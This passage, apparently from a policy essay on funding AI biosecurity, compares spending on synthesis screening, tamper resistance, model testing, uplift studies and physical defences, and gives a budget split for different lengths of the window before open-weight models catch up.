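The cheapest way to spend a large budget better may be to first settle a question that the choice depends on. Suppose a funder has $50 million for either screening or tamper resistance. At the invented price used earlier, spending it on screening would bring screening forward by two and a half months and avoid 625 expected deaths. Suppose spending it on tamper resistance would add a year to the window and avoid 2,400 deaths, but only if the cost of undoing a filter rises quickly with model size. If the chance of that is one in five, tamper resistance would avoid 480 expected deaths, so the funder should choose screening.

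Suppose a study costing another $1 million could settle the question first. If the result was favourable, the funder would choose tamper resistance and avoid 2,400 deaths. Otherwise it would choose screening and avoid 625. Weighted by probability, the average is 980 deaths avoided, 355 more than without the study, so each extra death avoided would cost under $3,000. Even if the chance of a favourable result were only 1%, each would cost about $56,000, still less than the $80,000 for screening.

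A study is worth this much only if it is reliable and the funder would act on it. This one would repeat Maiwald and colleagues' protein-model experiment on language models, perhaps using a harmless subject as a stand-in. If recovery cost grew more slowly than model size, the funder could give up on pricing out attackers. If it grew nearly with the square of model size, which is roughly the rate needed for three years' protection under the earlier estimates, a large programme would deserve serious consideration. The $1 million is a guess and might not cover very large models, so the funder would still have to extrapolate somewhat.

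A new laboratory trial of uplift would not by itself change how a funder divides money between the window and a defence, because h drops out of the price rule. It would show how large the total budget should be, and whether the burden on scientists or a delay to an open-weight release is worth accepting. A trial that included trained biologists could also change the division, because safeguards and screening each stop a different share of trained biologists than of novices.

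Repeating Active Site's trial every six months would cost about $3.8 million a year. With a Hewlett Foundation grant, Stephen Turner and colleagues will examine how well AI test scores track real laboratory abilities (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). If they find a test that predicts laboratory results well, evaluators could run it on every new model at little cost and might need fewer trials.

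Moulange wants the same kind of randomised trial for defenders. Researchers would give the latest AI to some vaccine designers or public-health laboratories and measure whether they worked faster than those without it. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which has up to £200 million in credits and access, would be an obvious place to run the trial. If the AI users were no faster, the lab would know early to put its next pound into staff, samples or trials instead.

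### How the mix changes with the window

The division below is for a foundation that, at the end of 2026, has $100 million to spend over three years. The percentages are judgements, not results of the formula. The division leaves securing model weights to the companies that own them, and most of the cost of vaccines and cleaner air to governments.

| Use of the money | Four-month window | Two-year window | Already downloadable |
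|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of closed models | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Open-weight release policy and tamper resistance | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Synthesis screening | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Detection and protective equipment | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Uplift and other studies | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the window lasts four months, which is close to what the evidence on open-weight models suggests, strengthening safeguards so that they remove 60% of the risk instead of 40% would avoid about 400 expected deaths. That is worth some money, especially for testing the weakest provider. But the window will close long before most defences are ready, so most of the budget should go to defences that work against every model.

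The same improvement in safeguards would prevent about 2,400 deaths over a two-year window. Screening across the American market might be ready in late 2028 or 2029, so speeding it up modestly could bring it into force before a two-year window closed at the end of 2028. Screening would then catch even the attackers who had waited for the window to close. That makes both safeguards and screening good investments, and companies would also have far more reason to protect their model weights from theft.

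If a model with a dangerous ability is already downloadable, safeguards on closed models can no longer delay misuse of that ability, and the money should move to physical defences. AI companies could also relax refusals whose only effect is to deny scientists help they can get elsewhere, after checking that their own service doesn't make that help much easier to use. A small budget for testing closed models still makes sense, because safeguards can delay misuse of newer abilities that downloadable models don't yet have.
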